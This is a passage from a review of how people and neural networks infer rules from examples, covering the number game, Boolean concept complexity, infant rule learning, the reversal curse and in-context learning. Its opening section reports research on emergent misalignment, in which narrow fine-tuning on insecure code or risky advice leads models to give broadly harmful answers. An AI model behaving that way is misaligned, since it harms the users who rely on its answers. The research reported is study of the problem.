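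Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a simpler predictor of harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations for the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from that average. The greater the distance, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The stronger correlation partly reflects the method, since the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, but they found the same pattern in many other layers.

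Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to train a model to learn the narrow rule. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They wanted a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers elsewhere. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage was between 1 and 5 points out of 100. With only 24 questions it reached 19 points, but it shrank steadily as they added questions, so it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. This agrees better with Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results than with their code results, and financial advice, like medicine, is closer to ordinary questions than code is.

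### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful one. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have found directions in models' activations that increase or reduce misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported that the direction was nearly the same in models fine-tuned on different harmful data.

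Li and colleagues found that this holds only for similar datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. When the researchers simply instructed models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data. These results are good evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere, but fine-tuning may still strengthen harmful characters mainly in situations that resemble the training examples.

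Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training, and harmful patterns from the original training text reappear. Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation, about 0.3, between a misaligned model's scores on individual questions and those of the version that had never had safety training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more when trained on insecure code. However, their initial alignment didn't predict the gap between the effects of secure and insecure code, so the larger loss probably reflects how sensitive the models are to fine-tuning in general. Erosion alone can't easily explain why secure code does so little damage.

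Another explanation is that the model learns what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. The educational control supports this, since it kept the insecure answers but changed the reason for the request. But Li and colleagues showed that the format of the examples matters too. They rewrote medical advice as small computer functions, and insecure code as conversational advice, without changing the content. On average, this cut the misalignment rate by 52.5%.

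These explanations are partly compatible. Earlier training makes some broad rules easy to adopt, the implied intention affects which of those rules fit the examples, and similarity to the examples affects how far the chosen rule spreads. Researchers can't yet use any of these explanations to predict how strongly a new model will respond to a new dataset. Domingues and colleagues report that penalties for unnecessary changes during fine-tuning reduce the effect but don't remove it.

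### Facts learned in only one direction

Fine-tuning can also produce a rule that is too narrow. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. Given a description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. For facts trained with the name first, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

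GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from the same pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, so this evidence is weaker.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the failure to the task of predicting the next token. The probability that a name $a$ and a description $b$ belong together can be written in two ways:

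$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$$

Sentences that start with the name train the model to predict the description from the name. Although both refer to the same person, the loss on those sentences doesn't require the model to predict the name from the description. A narrow rule about what follows "Daphne Barrington" therefore fits the data as well as the fact itself does. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) added reversed text during fine-tuning. For facts that had appeared with the name first, a model with 7 billion weights went from 0% to nearly 100% on questions that gave the description and asked for the name.

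Fine-tuning spreads harmful behaviour to unrelated questions but doesn't carry a fact from one word order to another. This may be because a single change in behaviour can affect many answers at once, while a reversed fact needs a new link between one description and one name. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions, but a general shift like this doesn't supply that link.

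### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Despite this failure, Berglund and colleagues found that language models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Learning from the prompt in this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared it with fine-tuning, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions.

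Berglund and colleagues tested a model on facts about invented celebrities by asking it to choose the right name from four. It was right almost every time when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. Before fine-tuning, it did about as well as guessing, so fine-tuning made it worse than chance. It had learned to favour names that followed descriptions in the training data, whatever description it was given. The model had therefore overgeneralised a pattern in the wording of the facts, while generalising too little from the facts themselves.

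Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with invented words, and described it in 2,200 short documents. After fine-tuning, the model answered reversed questions correctly more often than chance. The researchers suggest that related facts can help the model find the answer. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it link eagles back to birds. In-context learning still did better overall, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

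To improve the fine-tuning data, the researchers then put the documents in the model's prompt and had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set came close to in-context learning on the celebrities and did better than it in many of the tests with invented categories.

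## How people infer a rule from a few examples

Networks trained by gradient descent often need thousands of examples to settle on a rule, but people will settle on one after three or four. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study how people do this, which he described in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, players overwhelmingly chose the powers of two, although "even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "powers of two except 4 and 32" also fit those examples.

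### Priors, likelihoods and the size of a rule

Tenenbaum explained the choice with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a rule $h$ after a set of examples $X$:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\,P(X \mid h)$$

The *prior* $P(h)$ is the probability the player gives the rule before seeing any examples. The *likelihood* $P(X \mid h)$ is the probability of getting these examples if the rule is true. The *posterior* $P(h \mid X)$ is the product of the two, scaled so that the posteriors of all the rules add up to 1.

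Suppose the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If a rule covers $|h|$ numbers, each of them has probability $1/|h|$ of being the next example, so $n$ examples that all fit the rule have likelihood

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

A rule has zero likelihood if any example doesn't fit it. Among the rules that fit, those that cover fewer numbers get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum called this the *size principle*. For example, 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are even, but only six are powers of two (2 to 64, leaving out 1 as the Gureckis Lab does in a teaching version of the game).

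| Examples | Likelihood, powers of two | Likelihood, even numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 8 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 0.028 | 0.0004 | 69 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 0.0046 | 0.000008 | 579 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 0.00077 | 0.00000016 | about 4,800 to 1 |

If the rule were "even numbers", four numbers drawn at random would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a teaching text, calls this a suspicious coincidence.

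The size principle alone doesn't explain why people infer "powers of two". "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four numbers already seen, so its likelihood is five times that of "powers of two". A player who gave every rule the same prior would always conclude that the program accepts only the examples. Tenenbaum's model avoids this through its inductive bias, the prior, which is in effect zero for such rules because the model leaves them out.

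The negative logarithm of this product is a sum, $-\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(X \mid h)$, which corresponds to description length, the measure that Marty and colleagues used for networks. The first term corresponds to the bits needed to state the rule, and the second to the bits needed to encode the data. Encoding the four examples takes about 12 fewer bits with "powers of two" than with "even numbers", so "even numbers" would be preferred only if it took over 12 fewer bits to state.

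### When the examples don't come from the rule

Now suppose a friend who doesn't know the rule picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random, and the program answers yes or no. Whichever rule is true, the friend has a 1 in 100 chance of picking 16, and the program will say yes to it. If the first four picks are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the result has probability $(1/100)^4$ under either rule. The ratio is 1 to 1 and would stay there however many more powers of two the friend picked. Picking only powers of two is an odd coincidence, but the rule had no influence on the picks. Only a number that fits one rule but not the other, such as 10, can distinguish the two rules.

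A learner's confidence in a rule should depend on how the examples were chosen, and a wrong assumption about how they were chosen can produce a false rule. Suppose a teacher has even numbers in mind but, out of habit, gives only powers of two as examples. A pupil who assumes the examples were picked at random from the numbers that fit the rule will become almost certain that the rule is "powers of two". Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, described in a later section, puts people in a similar position.

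Ordinary training of a neural network classifier has no equivalent of the size principle, because the loss does not measure how probable the inputs were.

### Between a hunch and a rule

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people saw either one or four example numbers and rated how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to the same set. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9 and 6, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly every rating was close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below 0.5 about two or three numbers beyond them.

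The model can produce all three patterns because it doesn't have to pick a single rule. To find the probability that a new number $y$ belongs to the concept $C$, it adds up the posteriors of all the rules that include $y$:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X)$$

Suppose a player considers only four rules, all equally likely at first: powers of two (6 numbers), squares (10), multiples of four (25) and even numbers (50).

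| New number | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.69 | over 0.999 |
| 36 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

After one example, all four rules are still plausible, and the player's guesses look like judgements of similarity to 16. After four examples, one rule has nearly all the probability, and the player appears to be following it.

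When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the candidate rules are ranges of neighbouring numbers. The range 16–23 contains 8 numbers and 15–24 contains 10, so the smaller range is favoured by only $(10/8)^4$, or 2.4 to 1. Many ranges stay plausible, and a number just outside the examples belongs to some but not others. People therefore learn quickly when the smallest rule that fits is much smaller than the alternatives, and slowly when many alternatives are about the same size. In another of Tenenbaum's experiments, where the possible concepts were rectangles, people needed about 50 examples to converge on the smallest rectangle that fit the examples.

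The full model had 5,083 rules, mostly ranges, and accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. Tenenbaum also tested two reduced versions. One kept the averaging but dropped the size principle, so it scored numbers only by how many rules they shared with the examples. It accounted for 74%, and its predictions did not sharpen after four examples. The other always chose the smallest rule that fitted, and accounted for 47%, because its predictions were far too certain after one example.

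### What the rules are made of

Tenenbaum had to write down his rules in advance, and no list could include every rule that people can learn. Another approach builds rules from parts, as sentences are built from words. The parts are simple features, such as "blue" and "small", and logical operators, such as "and", "or" and "not". When each combination also has a prior, usually lower for longer combinations, researchers call this a *probabilistic language of thought*. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) developed a Bayesian model of this kind.

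*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) describes a task that Piantadosi and colleagues used to test models of how people learn rules. People saw sets of one to five shapes, guessed which ones an invented adjective such as "wudsy" described, and then saw the right answers. "Wudsy" might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The last rule compares an object with the others in its set, so a model needs a way to represent "all" or "some" as well as "and", "or" and "not". According to Loo and colleagues, Bayesian models built from logical parts matched people's learning on such tasks far better than models based on similarity or typical examples.

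The idea that complicated rules are harder to learn goes back to an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins in 1961. Take objects that are black or white, square or round, and large or small, which makes eight kinds. There are 70 ways to choose four of them as members of a category, but if it doesn't matter which feature plays which part, these reduce to six types:

| Type | A shortest known rule | Feature words |
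|---|---|---|
| I | white | 1 |
| II | (black and square) or (white and round) | 4 |
| III | (white and not (square and large)) or (black and round and large) | 6 |
| IV | (white and not (square and large)) or (black and round and small) | 6 |
| V | (white and not (square and large)) or (black and square and large) | 6 |
| VI | (black and ((round and large) or (square and small))) or (white and ((round and small) or (square and large))) | 10 |

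People found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and Type VI hardest. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman noticed that this order exactly matches the last column, which gives each rule's *Boolean complexity*, the number of feature words in the shortest formula that picks out the category. Listing the four members would take 12 words for every type, so the measure shows how far a category can be compressed.

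Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members in the smaller group. His 215 participants spent 10 to 20 seconds looking at pictures of "amoebas" sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, then classified every amoeba from memory. Performance fell as complexity rose, and people did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Together, the two factors accounted for about half of the variation in performance. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the study, Chater (2000) called the result important but pointed out that it came from a restricted domain, and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept.

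The measure also depends on which operators count as basic. If the language included "exactly one of", Type VI would need only three feature words, because its members are the objects with an even number of the features black, square and large. That would make it simpler than Types III, IV and V, even though people find those easier to learn. As with Goodman's "green" and "grue", a rule is simple only relative to a vocabulary. But here researchers can test the vocabulary. Piantadosi and colleagues gave their models different sets of operators and compared how well each set matched what people learned.

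### Do infants learn abstract rules?

Some of the knowledge behind people's priors must be learned, since nobody can favour powers of two without knowing about multiplication. The ability to form abstract rules might come much earlier. For two decades, the best-known evidence for this was a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues with seven-month-old infants.

The infants heard two minutes of three-syllable sequences that followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The researchers then played sequences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked towards the sound. Since the syllables were new, only the pattern could make one sequence more familiar than the other. In the first experiment, infants looked 40% longer on average when they heard the new pattern, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference. A second experiment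 with better-controlled sounds found the same preference in 15 of 16 infants. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants preferred the new pattern. Marcus argued that certain neural networks of the time couldn't learn such patterns because they couldn't represent a variable like A that could stand for any syllable.

Later studies found a much smaller effect or none. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 20 reports covering 1,318 infants and found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Infants were most likely to learn from material that meant something to them, such as speech, faces or pictures of animals. Rabagliati and colleagues warned that most of the studies were small and that journals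 had reasons to favour positive results. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, closely repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original sounds, and didn't find the effect.

The largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, published in September 2026), analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, using new syllables chosen to work across many languages. Infants looked at both patterns for almost exactly the same time, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an average difference of more than about 3%. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking time made no detectable difference. Visser and colleagues also report that the data favour no effect by about 30 to 1. That ratio should carry less weight than the narrow confidence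 interval, because their model treated enormous effects as no less plausible than small ones, which tilts the comparison towards no effect.

The results give little support to the idea that the average of zero hides learning, with some infants preferring the familiar pattern and others the new one. Earlier studies had found both preferences, but these results varied between laboratories by no more than chance would predict. Only 19 of the infants matched the original study in age, language and method, too few to settle whether its result would replicate under the same conditions. A follow-up, *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, tested 86 of the infants again six months later and still found no evidence of rule learning.

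Looking times may be a poor way to detect whether an infant has learned a rule. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of such projects that infant methods have limitations that larger samples can't remove. The 1999 experiment is no longer good evidence that infants can learn abstract patterns, though these results don't show that they can't.

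### What a new word could mean

Children's word learning provides better evidence of useful biases. Someone who points at a rabbit and says "rabbit" could mean the animal, its ears, its colour or what it is doing. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) lists several biases that narrow the choice. Children assume that a new word names a whole object, extend it to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same size or colour, and use social cues such as where the speaker is looking. In Bayesian terms, the first two are priors over meanings. Social cues can also show that the speaker chose the object as an example of the word, the condition under which the size principle is valid.

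Tenenbaum also tested the size principle on words. People saw photographs labelled with an invented word, such as "blicket", and picked other blickets from 24 objects. After one dalmatian, their choices spread gradually from dalmatians to other dogs and beyond. After three dalmatians, they kept mostly to dalmatians, since three random dogs would rarely all be the same breed. The Bayesian model accounted for 98% of the variation, although it needed an added preference for everyday categories like "dog".

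Qiu and Leong compared children with neural networks on the same task. They taught 24 children aged five to seven six invented categories each, defined by size, shape or surface pattern. For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds a pair, and the experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs. The researchers trained an image network on the same pairs. These are the proportions correct when the pairs made the relevant feature easy to isolate:

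| Category defined by | Children, one pair named | Network, one pair named | Children, six pairs named | Network, six pairs named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The children's bias towards shape helped them learn a shape category from a single named pair, while the network did little better than guessing. The bias did not help with size categories. When other features varied as well, the children scored only 0.48 on these even with all six pairs named, while the network scored 1.00.

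The comparison between the network and the children is uneven. The network went through the pairs 200 times, with information about whether each unnamed pair belonged together, while the children only heard "Look at these!" The children's score also counted the category members they found, apparently with no penalty for accepting other objects. Five-year-olds already have years of experience with objects and their names, so the experiment can't show how much of the shape bias is innate.

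### Objections to the Bayesian account

A researcher can make a Bayesian model fit almost any set of answers by choosing the priors afterwards. Tenenbaum left two quantities free, the share of the prior that went to mathematical rules and the typical length of a range. He also chose which rules to include, guided by earlier studies of which digits people find similar. The choice of rules can't explain the full model's advantage over the version without the size principle, because both used the same rules. But the priors themselves still need independent support. The word experiment came closer to providing it, because Tenenbaum derived the possible meanings from people's separate judgements of how similar the objects were.

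Another objection is that people may not form rules at all. They could store the examples they have seen and judge new cases by similarity. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* describes most theories of concept learning at the time as versions of this idea. In its simplest form, which uses overall similarity, the idea wrongly predicts that Type II of the six problem types should be harder than Types III and IV, because only two pairs of category members in Type II differ in just one feature, compared with three pairs in Types III and IV. People find Type II easier. A similarity theory can explain this if learners pay less attention to size, which is irrelevant in Type II. Feldman notes that simulations had reproduced the order of difficulty, but with many adjustable quantities, so both rule and similarity theories can be criticised for being fitted after the fact. Tenenbaum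 thought that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum, and that the number of examples and the available rules determine where a judgement falls on it.

The account also doesn't explain how people reach their conclusions. Nobody thinks that players of the number game calculate 5,083 posteriors, and a language of thought allows an unlimited number of rules. Tenenbaum replied that the theory describes which conclusions the examples support, and that the brain may approximate them with simpler processes, such as judging similarity after one example and looking for the smallest rule after several. That is reasonable, but it means the theory can't by itself predict when people will fail to think of the right rule. A good fit to people's answers also doesn't prove that they combine logical parts in their heads. Loo and colleagues found that language models, which have no logical operators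 built in, matched people's answers on the "wudsy" task at least as well as the best Bayesian models, while apparently inferring different rules.

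## Learning rules from examples in the input

In *in-context learning*, a language model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This resembles the number game because the examples are still available when the learner infers the rule. Most of the earlier sections described *in-weights learning*, in which a network learns through changes to its weights during training.

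### Looking a label up or remembering it

Suppose a transformer receives the sequence "lamp 4, fish 9, boot 1, fish" and has to supply the next label. It could arrive at 9 in two ways. If "fish" went with 9 in many training sequences, gradient descent may have stored that pairing in the weights, and the network would answer 9 even if the sequence contained "fish 3" instead. Or the network may have learned to find the earlier copy of the last word and repeat the label that followed it, which also works for words that never appeared in training.

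A transformer can carry out this procedure with its attention heads. At each position $i$ in the sequence, a head computes a list of numbers $q_i$ and compares it with a list $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to that point. Leaving out a scaling constant, it turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

The head then copies information to position $i$ from the other positions in these proportions. Looking up a label takes two heads, one in each of two layers:

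1. In the first layer, each label's position gives most of its attention to the item before it and copies that item's identity. The position of "9" now also holds the information "came after fish".
2. In the second layer, the final "fish" gives most of its attention to the position that holds "came after fish", and copies the 9 from there as the answer.

Researchers call this arrangement an *induction head*. Gradient descent produces it during training, so in-context learning depends on earlier in-weights learning. The weights store the method but not the pair "fish 9", which exists only in the activations while the network processes that sequence.

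### Three steps clockwise

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and transformers a task they could solve either by learning a rule or by memorising answers. The experiments involved 530 people in total. Each person saw a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven numbers, with a query picture in the centre. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the query, and the right answer was the number three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They pressed a digit from 0 to 9 and then saw the correct answer. Since each picture kept its number throughout training, they could also ignore the ring and memorise each picture's number.

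The researchers varied how often the same pictures came back as queries. They used a *Zipf distribution*, which gives the $k$-th most common of $N$ pictures the probability

$$f(k) = \frac{1/k^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/j^{\alpha}}$$

When the exponent $\alpha$ is 0, all pictures are equally common, and no query appeared twice in 150 training trials. Queries repeat more often at higher exponents. The most common picture was the query in 25 trials at $\alpha = 1$, 92 at $\alpha = 2$ and 139 at $\alpha = 4$, where two other pictures were the queries in the remaining 11.

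Two tests without feedback then measured each strategy separately. In the first, the query was new and the ring contained a copy of it, so only the three-step rule could give the answer. The second used a query picture seen earlier, with no copy in the ring, so the answer could only come from memory. Guessing among the ten digits would be correct 10% of the time.

| Training | New pictures, people | New pictures, transformers | Old pictures, people | Old pictures, transformers |
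|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different ($\alpha = 0$) | 85.7% | about 100% | 7.3% | chance |
| Highly repetitive ($\alpha = 4$) | 17.0% | about 10% | 97.4% | about 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched from the rule to memory at an exponent of around 1. The researchers also ran trials in which the two strategies conflicted, because the ring pointed to a different number from the one the picture had in training. People followed the ring after varied training, but the more repetitive their training had been, the more often they gave the number they remembered. A repeat of the experiment with 120 new participants produced the same pattern.

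The result at $\alpha = 0$ is not very surprising, because no picture came back and memory could never help. The result at $\alpha = 4$ is more informative, because the three-step rule was right on every trial there too, but participants had little reason to look for it once they knew one picture's number. Their 97.4% accuracy on old pictures is less impressive than it looks, because the test used the same frequencies as training and about nine in ten queries showed that one picture. Training accuracy reached about 86% by the end, with no detectable effect of $\alpha$, so it did not reveal these differences.

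To see how people applied the rule, the researchers blurred the screen for another 40 participants, who had to move a small clear window with the mouse. On trials with new pictures, those who had trained at $\alpha = 0$ uncovered the copy of the query 84.5% of the time and the number three steps further along 82.8% of the time. Those who had trained at $\alpha = 2$ did so 43.0% and 32.6% of the time. The transformer's two heads performed operations corresponding to people's, except that the first head linked every picture in the ring to its number at once, while people linked only the one they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield caution that this similarity doesn't mean brains and transformers run the same algorithm.

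The transformers and the people also learned at different speeds. Each transformer trained on 640,000 sequences (5,000 steps of 128 sequences each), while each person had 150 trials. They were similar in which strategies they adopted.

A feed-forward network, which receives the whole sequence at once but has no attention, and an LSTM both learned the training task easily, but neither learned to use the ring for new pictures. Each had as many layers and weights as the transformer. Other researchers have trained both types to learn in context under particular conditions, so attention seems to make this kind of learning easier without being essential to it.

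### Mixing and ordering the examples

Hardly any learner in this experiment acquired both strategies. Only five of 127 people did well on both tests. At $\alpha = 1$, some transformers relied on the ring and others on memory, so averaging their results would give the false impression that each could do a little of both.

A different mixture worked better. The researchers drew half of the queries from the varied distribution and half from the repetitive one with $\alpha = 2$, in random order. After this training, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests.

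They then kept the mixture and changed only the order. People who saw the varied trials first did better on new pictures than people who saw the repetitive trials first, and just as well on old ones. Transformers gained nothing from either order. They learned the strategy that suited the first half of training, then lost it while learning the one that suited the second half, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

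Only people did better when they saw diverse examples before repetitive ones than when they saw them in the opposite order. No other comparison between orders was statistically significant, including those with orders that alternated the two kinds of trial. Early repetition may therefore hold people back, which would explain the results at least as well as a special advantage from early variety.

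### When learning in context leaves less to store

*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) proposes a reason why learning from examples in the input competes with learning through weight changes. When a network can get the answer from its input, its loss is low, so the gradient is small and the weights barely change. They change more when the input doesn't help, because the errors are larger. This is much like gradient starvation, except that the in-context procedure, rather than an easy feature, keeps the loss low.

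The account predicts that learners will retain less of what they can infer quickly. Russin and colleagues cite human studies that fit this prediction. When participants could hold the information in working memory, their brains showed weaker error signals, and they later remembered the material less well.

Russin and colleagues also used the account to explain why the best order of examples depends on the task. In an earlier study, people learned categories of objects with two features. When a simple rule on one feature defined the categories, people did about 0.47 standard deviations better if the examples of each category were grouped together. When the categories depended on both features in a way that is hard to put into words, they did about 0.33 standard deviations better if the examples were shuffled.

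Russin and colleagues built a version of this task with 64 objects, such as lines of eight lengths and eight orientations. A transformer saw 32 of them with their categories and had to classify the rest. A network that started with random weights and could learn only by changing them did better with shuffled examples in both versions of the task. When the examples were grouped by category, training on the second category overwrote what the network had learned about the first.

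The researchers then trained a network on many different one-feature tasks until it could learn a new task from the 32 examples in its input, with its weights frozen. This network did better with blocked examples when the rule was simple. When no simple rule worked, in-context learning led to errors that changed the weights, and shuffled examples helped again. One network thus reproduced both human effects, which psychologists had usually explained with two separate learning systems.

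The blocked advantage is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers used blocked examples in all of the network's earlier tasks so that its in-context learning would have this advantage. A test on language models provides better support. Without further training, these models also did better with blocked examples on a different task, in which an animal's colour and species determined where it belonged on a grid.

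### Language models on the "wudsy" task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers learned one rule in context. A language model, trained on a large and varied body of text, can pick up many different rules from its prompt. Loo and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and 2024 on the 112 rules that Piantadosi and colleagues had given to people. Of these, 34 concerned only an object's own features, and the other 78 involved the rest of the set. For each rule, a model saw about 75 objects in 25 sets, with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" in place of pictures, and received the correct labels in its prompt after each set. These are the shares of correct labels in the last quarter of the objects:

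| Learner | Rules about the object's own features | Rules involving the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 69.7% |

The best models were about as accurate as people overall, though GPT-4 did worse on rules that involved the other items in the set. An earlier study had found GPT-4 much less accurate than people on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompt wording or an update to the model could explain the difference.

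In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule as well as label the objects. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time. They counted the final rule as correct if it fitted every object whose label GPT-4 had been shown. For rules about an object's own features, GPT-4's final rule was correct in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model built from logical parts. For rules involving the rest of the set, the figures were 0% and 22.7%.

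GPT-4 tended to list combinations of features that had been right so far. When the rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", it answered "small blue circle". This fitted 98% of the labelled objects, so a score based only on labels would hardly have revealed that the rule was false. When the rule was "circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4 ended with "large green or medium yellow circle", which fitted only 71%. The Bayesian model had an operator for this kind of relation and found a rule that fitted every object.

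This shows that GPT-4 and the Bayesian model infer different rules, but not which one's rules are more like people's. Piantadosi and colleagues had asked participants to describe their rules, but didn't analyse the descriptions because they were much vaguer than the participants' choices. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may add features to a rule to fit each new example instead of looking for the shortest rule.

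A third experiment compared the learners' mistakes. The Bayesian model had been fitted to people's answers, so Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers too, then tested both on new lists of objects. Gemma's predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and matched them more closely than the Bayesian model's did. Gemma's accuracy often dropped on the same objects as people's did. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct labels was 92.7% accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the match.

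Gemma still has one advantage in the comparison, because fine-tuning changed about 2% of its weights, roughly 140 million numbers, far more than anyone adjusts in a Bayesian model of this kind. In a fourth experiment, the researchers tested whether Gemma had merely learned people's habits for each rule. They left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, and Gemma matched people on those rules as well as before. But the 20 rules were built from the same parts as the other 92. On two rules of a new kind, about which colour was in the majority or minority, fine-tuning made almost no difference. Gemma also never learned "same colour as another object", which people and the Bayesian model both learned.

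### Harder rules in a prompt

Feldman found that people have more trouble with categories that take a longer formula to define. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They invented the word "bnik" and gave it a different numerical meaning in each test. A prompt might state that there are 15 apples and Alice has 10 of them, so she has "bnik" of the apples. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to judge a new case.

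In this study, a meaning's complexity is the number of operators in its shortest definition. "Less than 5" needs one, while "between 5 and 10" needs three, because it combines "more than 5" and "less than 10" with "and". As complexity rose from one operator to five, the average accuracy of Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74%, and that of Gemma 2-9B from 83% to 66%. Across the four models tested, the correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each is based on only five averages.

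The effect is in the same direction as in people, but Wang and colleagues didn't give people the same prompts, so its size can't be compared. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show which rules the models inferred, because a model could get most cases of a complicated rule right by using a simpler false one. The researchers removed meanings that were nearly identical to simpler ones, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

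### The number game with language models

The number game allows a closer comparison, because it shows both whether a learner finds a rule and how widely it generalises. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, 255 sets of one to four example numbers. For each set, they asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept as the examples, and averaged the answers over ten runs. They compared the results with published answers from people and with Tenenbaum's Bayesian model.

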